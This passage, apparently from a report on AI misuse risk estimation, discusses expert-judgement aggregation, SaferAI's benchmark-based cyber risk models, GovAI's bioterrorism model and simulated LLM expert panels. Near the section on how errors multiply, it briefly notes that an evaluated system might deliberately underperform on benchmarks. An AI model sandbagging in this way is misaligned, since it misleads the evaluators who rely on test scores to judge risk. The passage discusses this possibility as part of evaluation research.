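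This instability is a reason not to optimise the cutoff. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 calibration questions. Compared with equal weighting, performance weighting reduced the error score on new questions by 13% to 19% without an optimised cutoff, but by little or nothing with one. Simulated experts may differ from each other more neatly than real ones do, but optimising shows no clear benefit in real panels either. In Cooke and colleagues' data, the typical error of the panel's central estimate was 37% of the true value when every expert kept some weight, 38% with an optimised cutoff, and 43% with equal weighting. These figures come from the same questions that set the weights, so they probably make both versions of performance weighting look more accurate than they are.

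### Clemen's criticism

The best-known challenge to performance weighting is Clemen's (2008) *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. Clemen asked whether the method gives experts a reason to be honest on each question, and whether it works on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

To test performance weighting on new questions, Clemen removed one calibration question at a time from each of 14 expert panels. He used the remaining questions to weight the experts, then predicted the missing answer from their weighted estimates. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of the 14 panels, which could easily be luck. Cooke recounts that Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund that stock market gurus never seem able to beat.

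Cooke replied with a different test. For each of 13 panels with at least 16 calibration questions, Cooke split the questions in half, set the experts' weights using one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, a result with a probability of about 0.1% if the methods were equally good.

Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and later illustrated this with a coin. Suppose one expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the panel's forecast is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining tosses favour the expert who said 80%, who gets four times as much weight as the other, and the panel's forecast for heads becomes

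4/5 × 80% + 1/5 × 20% = 68%

The panel therefore gives only a 32% chance to the tail it has to predict, and the same chance to a head when the missing toss is a head. Removing any question shifts weight towards the experts who got it wrong. Over ten tosses, the panel assigns the actual results only about 1% of the probability that equal weighting would, even though the two methods give identical forecasts when no toss is missing.

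The argument is sound, and it applies to some extent when the analyst removes two questions out of ten. Any remaining bias in the 49-panel test would therefore have made performance weighting look worse than it is, yet it still performed better.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 panels but not in a later analysis of 40. Some of their figures also differ from those in the original studies. Eggstaff and colleagues did the most extensive test, using every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45 of those studies.

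Cooke argues that a score can encourage honest answers without identifying good experts. Suppose two forecasters predict rain on 1,000 days, each using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% on 100 days apiece. For the well-calibrated forecaster, the frequency of rain matches the forecast, so it rains on 5% of the days with a 5% forecast. For the other, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A standard score that rewards honesty on each forecast, where higher is better, gives the well-calibrated forecaster 0.665 and the other 0.835.

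Cooke thinks this is backwards, because the second forecaster's probabilities are wildly inaccurate. But anyone who noticed the pattern could use those forecasts to predict rain perfectly. Which forecaster is better depends on whether the user will use the probabilities as stated. In a risk model they usually will, since the model multiplies the experts' numbers, so Cooke's emphasis on calibration is reasonable there. Clemen's question still has some merit, because the Classical Model rewards honesty only over a long series of questions, not on each one.

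A further concern is that Cooke invented the method and co-wrote two of the main validation studies, which judge performance weighting by the same combined score that sets the weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses a different measure, the log score, which is higher the more probability a forecast gave to the true answer. It compares a Bayesian way of combining estimates with both weighting methods in 45 older panels. It found a 99.9% probability that the Bayesian method is better on average than equal weighting, but only a 66% probability that it is better than performance weighting. This suggests that equal weighting is easier to beat, though it isn't a direct comparison of the two weighting methods.

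Seven of the 49 panels still did worse with performance weighting. In the San Diego panel, performance weighting had a combined score of 0.61 on the questions that set the weights, compared with 0.36 for equal weighting. On new questions, it scored lower than equal weighting for every size of split, and less than half as much with the 80% split. An organiser who looked only at the original questions would have chosen the wrong method. Colson and Cooke suggest running the cross-validation before choosing a method, and considering equal weighting if performance weighting fails it.

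Hemming and colleagues found a modest benefit when they applied the Classical Model to eight groups from the Great Barrier Reef study. The median combined score was 0.41 with equal weighting and 0.50 or 0.60 with two optimised versions of performance weighting. The gain again came from narrower distributions, since median calibration was the same. But they didn't test the weights on new questions, and in some groups the optimised best estimate was less accurate than that of a middling participant. They conclude that performance weighting isn't guaranteed to improve the result in a given case.

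Performance weighting is most useful when some members of the panel are much less reliable than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied performance weighting to language models instead of people and found that its advantage became clearer when the panel included noisy members. If the only calibration questions available for a panel on AI misuse come from a different subject, equal weighting is safer.

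### Averaging ranges

With either kind of weighting, the analyst has to decide what to average. One option is to average the experts' percentiles, so the combined 5th percentile is the average of their 5th percentiles, and likewise for the other percentiles. Analysts often do this because it takes only a few seconds, and it is the usual last step in the IDEA protocol.

Averaging experts' percentiles can give absurd results. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert with a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another with a 90% range of 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely to contain the true value. The combined range is also as narrow as each expert's own, even though the two completely disagree.

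The alternative is to average the probabilities that the experts give each possible value. Half the combined probability is then around 0 to 1 and the other half around 10 to 11, so the 90% range runs from about 0 to about 11. This takes more work because the analyst has to fill in each expert's whole distribution from three percentiles.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows mathematically why the results differ. If two experts' distributions have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with variance

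(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

The last term measures the disagreement between the experts. Averaging percentiles removes this term, so the variance of the combined distribution is at most the average of the two experts' variances. If both distributions in the example are normal, each has a standard deviation of about 0.3. Averaging percentiles keeps the standard deviation at 0.3, while averaging probabilities raises it to about 5.

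In studies of real experts, averaging percentiles also produced less well-calibrated estimates than averaging probabilities. Cooke found that averaged percentiles failed the test of statistical accuracy in 28 of the 49 panels, while averaged probabilities failed in two panels with equal weighting and three with performance weighting. In Hemming and colleagues' eight reef groups, 90% ranges from averaged percentiles typically contained 77% of the true answers, compared with 85% for averaged probabilities.

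Averaging only experts' middle estimates can also produce large errors. In the food poisoning panel, where the true number of contaminated beef samples was 200, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Over 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging middle estimates was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median. Weighting the distributions by each expert's performance raised this ratio only to 1.65. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty and averaging their whole distributions, which an organiser can do without calibration questions.

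Some researchers defend averaging percentiles. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean but that averaging percentiles always gives a narrower distribution, and it reports evidence from professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation that this can be an advantage. Taylor and Meng also consider the wider spread from averaging probabilities a significant weakness. If every expert is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities will produce a distribution that is too wide. But experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so the extra width tends to correct an error.

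*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes a compromise: taking the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each value. This is better calibrated than averaging probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated, but an organiser can't assume that either condition holds.

Cooke does recommend averaging percentiles to fill a gap between two estimates. Suppose experts have estimated how much a plume of pollution will have spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, and the analyst needs a figure for 15 km. Averaging probabilities could make the 15 km estimate more uncertain than the 20 km one, which wouldn't make sense. An analyst might face the same problem after a panel has estimated the uplift from a weak AI system and a strong one, but not from a system in between.

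### Combining chances of a rare event

For a one-off event, the analyst combines the experts' best estimates of the probability, using the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a chance of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. For the four epidemic estimates, the analyst converts each one to odds, multiplies them together, takes the fourth root and converts the result back to a probability:

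(0.00100 × 0.00301 × 0.0101 × 0.111)^(1/4) ≈ 0.0076, or about 0.76%

The table shows how each rule responds when one expert changes their mind.

| Rule | 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 10% | Highest estimate rises to 20% | Lowest estimate falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.85% | 5.35% | 2.83% |
| Median | 0.65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.76% | 0.93% | 0.24% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. The geometric mean of odds is less sensitive to a high estimate, but one expert who gives a tiny probability can lower it a lot, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. The median stays the same if the highest estimate is raised or the lowest is lowered.

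The mean is more than four times the median, a gap nearly as large as the AI effects that panels report, such as the fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. If one panel published its mean and another its median, a reader could mistake the difference for an effect of AI even if the experts on both panels held identical views.

Using the same rule throughout doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the four experts' original estimates were for a world without a new AI system, and that adding the system changes only the most worried expert's estimate, from 10% to 20%. The panel's combined estimate then rises by 88% using the mean, by 22% using the geometric mean of odds, and not at all using the median. An organiser should therefore choose the rule before seeing the estimates, and publish each expert's estimate alongside the combined one.

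The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, but the essay argues for the ordinary average, 5.5%. The average is correct if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be, because there is then a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 10%.

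The argument is weaker if the experts have different pieces of evidence about the same situation. Evidence multiplies odds, so it is natural to combine their estimates as odds. If the extreme estimates are likely to be slips, the median is the safest choice. A panel on AI misuse may have all three causes of disagreement at once.

### Extremising

Even the geometric mean of odds can be too cautious when experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts both start from a 50% chance, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the two odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%, but any average of the two estimates is 80%.

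Extremising corrects this by pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. The analyst averages the logarithms of the experts' odds and multiplies the result by a factor greater than 1. In this example, a factor of 2 gives 94%. In practice, analysts choose the factor that would have worked best on past questions.

For rare events, extremising can push the answer in the wrong direction. A factor of 1.5 moves the epidemic estimate further from 50%, lowering it from 0.76% to about 0.07%, but the experts probably didn't start from 50%. If they all started from a historical rate of 0.3% a year and raised their estimates because of their evidence, then combining that evidence should raise the estimate further. Applying the same factor to the distance from 0.3% gives about 1.2%, 18 times the first result. With no record of AI-assisted epidemics to guide the choice of factor or starting point, an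 organiser has little basis for extremising such an estimate.

Extremising also fails if the experts have the same evidence. If both experts who said 80% had read the same test report, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 80% would be the right combined estimate.

### Why more experts may add little

Averaging experts' estimates can cancel out their errors only if the errors differ, because a mistake they all make stays in the average. Hemming and colleagues note that the experts needn't be unbiased, as long as they are diverse and have some relevant information.

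A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra experts. Suppose n experts make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average of the group is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, ten experts are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. However many the organiser adds, they will never be worth more than five.

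It is unclear how strongly experts' errors are usually correlated. Cooke and colleagues mention research on older panels in which very few experts showed large correlations. But experts on AI misuse may be more alike than those on most panels because they have so little evidence to draw on, and many will have read the same few benchmark results and uplift trials. For example, if they all relied on the trial of novices in mid-2025, they would all be judging today's systems by older models that gave worse advice. Their estimates might agree closely and all be too low, and the spread of their answers would not reveal the problem.

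Performance weighting doesn't remove shared errors, because it scores each expert separately. Two experts who rely on the same report can both score well and receive large weights, so the report counts twice. If several calibration questions are about the same AI system, one wrong belief could also make an expert miss them all, and the calibration score would treat this as several separate errors. In the simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, scores that were too low for every expert still reduced the weight of the badly calibrated experts, provided they were clearly worse than the rest.

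Shared assumptions can matter even more than shared sources. Suppose eight of ten experts assume that novices can't learn the necessary laboratory skills from an AI system, and put the yearly risk at 0.2%. The other two assume that novices can, and put it at 5%. The median is 0.2% and the mean is 1.16%. But if the eight all took their assumption from one influential paper, the fact that most of the experts share it is no evidence that it is true. An organiser who thought the two assumptions equally likely would arrive at 2.6%. To discover such assumptions, the organiser has to ask the experts what they are assuming as well as what they estimate. The organiser can then ask every expert to estimate the risk under each assumption and, separately, how likely each assumption is to be true.

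## Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

Experts can interpret test results rather than replace the tests. In this hybrid approach, evaluators measure a system's benchmark score, and a panel of experts estimates what that score would mean for a real attack.

Experts can also give estimates for scores that no system has reached yet. An evaluator who tests a new system can then look up the estimate for its score without assembling another panel.

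### From a scenario to a yearly loss

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed this approach for cyberattacks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as a combination of scenario building, which traces how a hazard leads to harm, and risk estimation, which puts numbers on how likely and how severe each path is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps:

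1. Choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Break the scenario into risk factors, which are quantities that someone can estimate separately.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. These figures are the baseline.
4. Pick a benchmark that is relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if the attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
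6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of yearly losses.

At its simplest, the calculation is

yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is $10 million. Now suppose AI raises the success rate by half, to 6%, and each of the other three factors by a fifth. The yearly loss rises to about $26 million, 2.6 times the baseline, although no factor has risen by more than half.

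The chance of success is usually a product too, because an attacker has to complete several steps. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step, assuming the attacker has completed the one before. If an attacker could use either of two routes, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. With independent chances of 30% and 20%, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

The baseline comes from incident reports, published statistics and past cases. These data are poor, since attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. An expert therefore reviews the figures, but may accept them without enough scrutiny. SaferAI tested for this by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and someone who spots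 a planted error may still accept a figure that is moderately wrong.

SaferAI uses benchmarks rather than uplift trials to link AI capabilities to harm, because evaluators can easily repeat a benchmark on every new system. It picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, it asks experts what value a factor would have if that task were the hardest one the system could solve, meaning that the system succeeds more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at anything harder. Experts should also consider what such a system could probably do beyond the skills the task requires. Their answers give about five points on a curve, and the analyst fills in the rest.

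Experts answer in the IDEA format, and the analyst fits a probability distribution to each answer. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each factor from these distributions, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely yearly losses of different sizes are.

Multiplying the best guesses would be quicker, but it would usually give too low an average loss. If a factor's smallest possible value is a, its most likely value is m and its largest possible value is b, SaferAI calculates its average as

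(a + 4m + b) / 6

If an attack will most likely cause $500,000 in damage but could cause anywhere from $100,000 to $3 million, the average is $850,000. Rare, expensive attacks raise the average, and a calculation that uses only the most likely figure leaves them out.

In each round of the simulation, the computer takes every factor from the same randomly chosen expert. This matters when some experts are more worried than others across all factors. Suppose one expert's estimates are twice as high as another's for each of three factors. When the factors are multiplied, the first expert's result is eight times the second's, and the simulation produces each result half the time. If the computer chose an expert separately for each factor, it would produce one of these two extremes only a quarter of the time, and the experts would seem to agree more than they do.

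### The March 2025 pilot

Murray and colleagues tried the central part of the method on a single attack step. Experts estimated the chance that a criminal group that had tricked its way into a large company's systems would succeed in creating and deploying malware. The baseline was 25%, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study. The experts were told to assume that the group had full access to the AI system, so safeguards did not affect their estimates.

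The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 computer security puzzles. Its measure of difficulty is the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. The researchers chose five puzzles, with solution times from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

They invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of the 11 couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and give an estimate, five minutes for discussion, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate.

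The panel estimated that the chance of success would rise from the 25% baseline to 30–35% with the models of that time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The second range is wide largely because the two groups of experts reached different conclusions.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that real malware development involves many connected problems, unlike a neat, isolated puzzle. Its members also thought that few criminals know how to use a language model effectively.

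After the workshop, Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The published estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from only five people, three in group A and two in group B. The table shows the average final estimates of those five.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
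| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest puzzle, group A's average estimate is 47 percentage points above the baseline and group B's is 13 points above it. The average of all five experts is 58%, but no expert gave an estimate within 11 points of that. The overall average also depends on how many experts happened to hold each view. With two experts in group A and three in group B, instead of the reverse, it would have been about 51%.

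The groups differed slightly before they discussed the first puzzle. Group A's three experts began with estimates between 27% and 35%, while group B's two said 25% and 25.5%. Discussion may then have widened the gap. On the last puzzle, one member of group B wrote that the discussion had led them to think more about whether the puzzle resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. The groups held separate discussions, so the workshop can't show whether they would have agreed after hearing each other's arguments.

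The two groups disagreed about whether the puzzles were good evidence. Both were told exactly what the model could do, so a more accurate benchmark score would not have settled the disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials.

The format probably caused some of the variation too. Experts wanted to know how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or only once. They made different assumptions about these details when they answered. Some also said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimate each time, so the rising numbers in the table may partly reflect the order of the questions.

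### The December 2025 panel

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They selected nine scenarios, from simple phishing to state espionage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, a ransomware attack by mid-level criminals on small businesses. For the other eight, they used language models as simulated experts.

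The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten risk factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so a complete set was 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate required the full IDEA format and written reasons, over two rounds. To reduce the work, the researchers left out factors with a baseline chance of at least 85%, which AI could hardly raise. The workload may help explain why so few experts took part, and those nine may not be typical of the 43.

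The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues note that this could be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers and the damage have no such limit. Disagreement over quantities can have a large effect on the estimate of total harm. Suppose two experts agree on everything except one input. If they put the chance of success at 40% and 60%, their totals differ by a factor of 1.5, but if they put the number of criminal groups at 100 and 1,000, their totals differ by a factor of ten. Neither expert can learn much about the number of groups from a model's score on security puzzles.

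The researchers also tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.8 mostly gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the average, but for the expert at 0.08 the two were almost unrelated.

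Murray and colleagues suggest that experts with a high correlation adjust their uncertainty appropriately, while others may be consistently overconfident or underconfident. This is much weaker evidence than a calibration score, because the whole group could be wrong. An expert who knows something the others don't should be both confident and far from the average. The calculation also ignores experts' stated confidence in their ranges, so it treats a range given with 60% confidence the same as one given with 95%.

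Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a factor a value three times lower than its baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor, however hard the task was. The panel had only nine people, so such answers can noticeably affect the results.

The average simulated loss based on the human estimates was above the range that covered the middle half of the results. So at least three quarters of the simulated losses were below the average, because a minority of very large losses pulled it up. The average alone would give a misleading idea of a typical simulated year.

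Several simplifications also push the estimates in different directions. The researchers assumed that attackers would adopt AI while defences stayed the same, which makes the estimated losses too high if defenders use AI as well. They also asked experts about average damage, and Murray and colleagues say extreme events are hard to estimate by intuition. If experts gave too little thought to rare disasters, the estimated losses are too low, but nobody knows whether this error is larger than the first.

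Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which part of an attack defenders should concentrate on. In the example with a yearly loss of $10 million, measured by the logarithms of the increases, the higher chance of success accounts for 43% of the effect of AI, and each of the other three factors accounts for 19%.

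Even a good set of estimates can become outdated when models outgrow the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of it later that year. Once a system can solve every task, a later system might be much more capable but would get the same score, and therefore the same risk estimate. The organiser would then have to find a harder benchmark and convene the panel again.

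### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Righetti, who works at the non-profit research organisation GovAI, also multiplies factors but doesn't ask a panel to estimate every one. The model of lone attackers has six factors, and Righetti chooses a value for each from whatever evidence is available, including case studies, statistics, interviews and a survey. The table shows how much this evidence varies.

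| Factor | Evidence to draw on | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | Statistics on degrees and wealth | High |
| Chance of success in a laboratory | Conflicting expert opinions; uplift trials could help | Low |
| Chance of getting past obstacles outside the laboratory | No direct data; uplift trials could help | Medium |
| Chance that someone tries in a given year | Conflicting expert opinions; security agencies may know more | Low |
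| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | No public estimate | Low |
| Deaths in an epidemic | Records of natural pandemics | High |

To estimate success in the laboratory, Righetti needs to know how long would-be attackers keep trying. No direct data exist, so Righetti uses reference classes, which are groups of similar cases with known outcomes. In case studies of past plots, 46% to 58% of the attackers kept going for at least three months, and 5% to 45% for at least a year. Surveyed experts and superforecasters gave median estimates of about 35% for three months and 5% for a year. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The final estimates are that, among people who put in at least one month, 32% keep going for at least three months and 8% for at least a year.

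Using several kinds of evidence makes it less likely that one bad source will ruin an estimate, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each source. Here, Righetti alone decided. When asked whether a virus capable of causing an epidemic was within reach, survey participants split into two groups, and some seemed confused by the question. Righetti gave the survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. The estimated chance that a release causes an epidemic is the product of three rough figures, 40%, 50% and 80%. That product is 16%, which appears in the model as "about 20%". There are good reasons to keep the conversations private, but outsiders can't check whether another author would have reached the same figures from them.

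The model also shows that a test result may determine only a small part of a risk estimate. Righetti's AI scenario makes five changes, and only one of them, the higher success rate of science and engineering graduates, would come from a hypothetical trial. The rest are assumptions. Righetti assumes that the same AI system would double the success rate of people with doctorates in laboratory biology, from 20% to 40%, and also help less qualified people. Righetti also doubles the chance that anyone without such a doctorate would make an attempt, in the belief that people are more willing to try something that is likely to work.

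Eleven of the reviewers gave their own estimates, which were mostly close to Righetti's. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers had just read Righetti's numbers in the report, so they may have anchored on them. Murray and colleagues raise the same concern about experts who review a finished model instead of building their own.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one

Both organisations break risk into parts. An organiser could instead describe the AI system to experts, show them all the test results and ask how much damage the system will cause in a year. It is not obvious which approach gives better estimates.

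*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues for asking experts narrow questions. An expert who has to estimate total damage must consider the number of attackers, their skills, their targets and the cost of each attack at once. A narrow question is easier to think about and to link to a particular benchmark. The separate answers also show where the risk comes from and which uncertain factor most deserves further research.

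The same work acknowledges that narrow questions can make estimates less accurate. An expert asked whether a group of skilled hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such groups succeed. If the organiser asks about particular routes instead, the model will miss any route the organiser leaves out. Experts may also imagine different methods, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

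Another problem is that the factors affect each other. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses rise sharply, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest targets may already have been hit. An expert who estimates total damage can take all this into account, at least roughly. In SaferAI's calculation, a higher chance of success doesn't automatically increase the number of attackers. Righetti adjusts for this by hand.

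Experts must also remember to estimate each step for attackers who have completed the earlier ones, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at each of three steps, while the rest have a 30% chance. The average chance at each step is 60%, and multiplying it three times gives 22%. But most of those who complete the first step are skilled, so the average chance of those who remain rises to 75% at the second step and 84% at the third. The correct answer is

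0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84 ≈ 38%

With ten such steps, the mistaken calculation gives 0.6% and the correct one gives 17%. Long chains of narrow questions can therefore make an attack seem far less likely than it is.

Narrow questions can also hide disagreement. Experts may give similar answers about each step but still disagree about the total risk because they doubt the organiser's list of steps. If the organiser never asks about the total, the final figure will look like the panel's view even though many experts might reject it. Broad questions can hide disagreement too, since two experts who both expect $1 billion of damage might have different attacks in mind.

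Broad questions make the most sense when experts have rich information about a system, such as records of how it behaved in realistic tests, because a single benchmark score would leave out most of that information. Narrow questions are more useful for deciding what to defend or what to test next. An organiser can ask both, as Righetti did by having the reviewers estimate the individual factors and also make overall judgements. If an expert's narrow answers imply a 1% risk but their direct estimate is 5%, they can look for the reason. They may have thought of a route that the model leaves out, or they may not have realised how many things would have to go right for the attacker.

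### How errors multiply

Small errors in the factors can add up to a large error in the total. If a model multiplies ten factors and each estimate is 20% too high, the total is too high by a factor of

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

A true loss of $10 million would appear as $62 million, though an organiser who looked at any one of the ten estimates would probably consider it quite accurate.

The total is much more accurate if the errors are independent. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2. The chance that all ten err in the same direction is 0.2%. The chance that five are too high and five too low, so that the errors cancel completely, is 25%. Usually the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is a factor of about 1.8.

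Real errors are likely to be somewhere in between. If each of n estimates is typically wrong by a factor of k, and the correlation between any two errors (measured on a logarithmic scale) is ρ, the typical error in the total is a factor of

k^√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The table shows the result for ten factors.

| Correlation between errors | Each estimate off by a factor of 1.2 | Each estimate off by a factor of 2 |
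|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 171 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 1,024 |

An error of a factor of 2 is plausible. In SaferAI's pilot, the two groups' average probability estimates for the hardest puzzle differed by a factor of 1.9, even though experts tend to agree more on probabilities than on quantities.

Errors are independent only if they have separate causes. Errors in the number of criminal groups and the size of ransom payments might come from unrelated data, and could well cancel. But when one expert estimates every factor, their general optimism or pessimism about AI affects all of them. The benchmark score is another shared cause, since the experts' estimates all depend on it. If evaluators fail to bring out everything a system can do, or if the system deliberately underperforms, every factor that depends on the score will be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative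 AI Risk Modeling* warns that this could matter more than any other uncertainty in the model. The simulation doesn't account for this possibility, and it draws each expert's factors separately, so its ranges are probably too narrow.

The same arithmetic shows when splitting a question improves accuracy. Suppose experts can estimate an attacker's overall chance of success to within a factor of 2. If the organiser splits the question into four steps with independent errors, the combined estimate will be more accurate only if experts can estimate each step to within a factor of about 1.4. If the errors all go in the same direction, each estimate must be within a factor of about 1.2. Splitting therefore helps only if the narrower questions are considerably easier to answer.

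Some errors shared by two scenarios cancel out when the organiser compares them as a ratio. If Righetti's figure for deaths per epidemic is double what it should be, expected deaths are also doubled both with and without AI, but the sevenfold increase is unaffected. The estimate of AI's relative effect can therefore be more reliable than the estimate of total deaths, even when experts know little about the baseline.

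Errors in the estimated effect of AI don't cancel in this way. Some participants in the pilot felt inclined to raise their estimates at each new task. If experts similarly raise each of ten factors by 20% when AI makes no difference to any of them, the model will show a sixfold increase in risk.

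## Using language models as the expert panel

SaferAI's nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, and its human experts covered only one scenario. Language models could supply the rest quickly and cheaply. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reran SaferAI's ransomware panel with simulated experts. Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. A Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months.

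### How a simulated panel works

The organiser writes a short description of each imaginary expert, called a persona, and gives it to a language model with the question and the evidence. Lorenz and Fritz's cyber panels had five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. The rest of the process follows Delphi, except that a language model also replaces the facilitator. It writes the anonymous summary of estimates and arguments that the personas read before revising their first answers. The analyst then combines the final estimates, for example by taking their mean or median.

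An organiser can repeat the whole exercise with a simulated panel, changing only one thing, such as the wording of a question or a piece of evidence. Each run can start without the earlier answers, which human experts would remember and might anchor on.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz first asked for numbers they could check. They used published scores of AI agents, which are language models with tools for carrying out tasks on a computer. The scores came from Cybench, which had 20 agents; CyberGym, which scores 23 agents on 1,507 known software vulnerabilities; and BountyBench, which scores 10 agents on detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in real systems.

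The researchers hid one score at a time, showed the panel the other scores and asked it to estimate the hidden one. Five personas each answered once and the researchers averaged their estimates, so this experiment didn't test the summary and revision steps. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, and the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the average of the visible scores |
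|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, off by 5.7 | 0.95, off by 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, off by 4.5 | 0.98, off by 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, off by 5.6 | 0.93, off by 4.9 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlations overstate the panels' skill. Agents are far better at patching flaws than at detecting them, so guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged only 0.71.

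Accuracy fell sharply when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation within a type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Ignorance can produce a negative correlation. If the hidden score is high, the average of the remaining scores is slightly lower, and vice versa, so someone who always guessed that average would get a correlation of exactly −1. Naming the agents restored most of the accuracy, but describing the benchmark made little difference.

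When the personas could see the agents' names, they could compare an agent with others they knew something about, but such reasoning can sound sensible and still be wrong. One persona estimated that GPT-4o would score about 30% on Cybench because it considered the model weaker than Claude Opus 4 but clearly stronger than o3-mini, which scored 22.5%. GPT-4o actually scored 12.5%.

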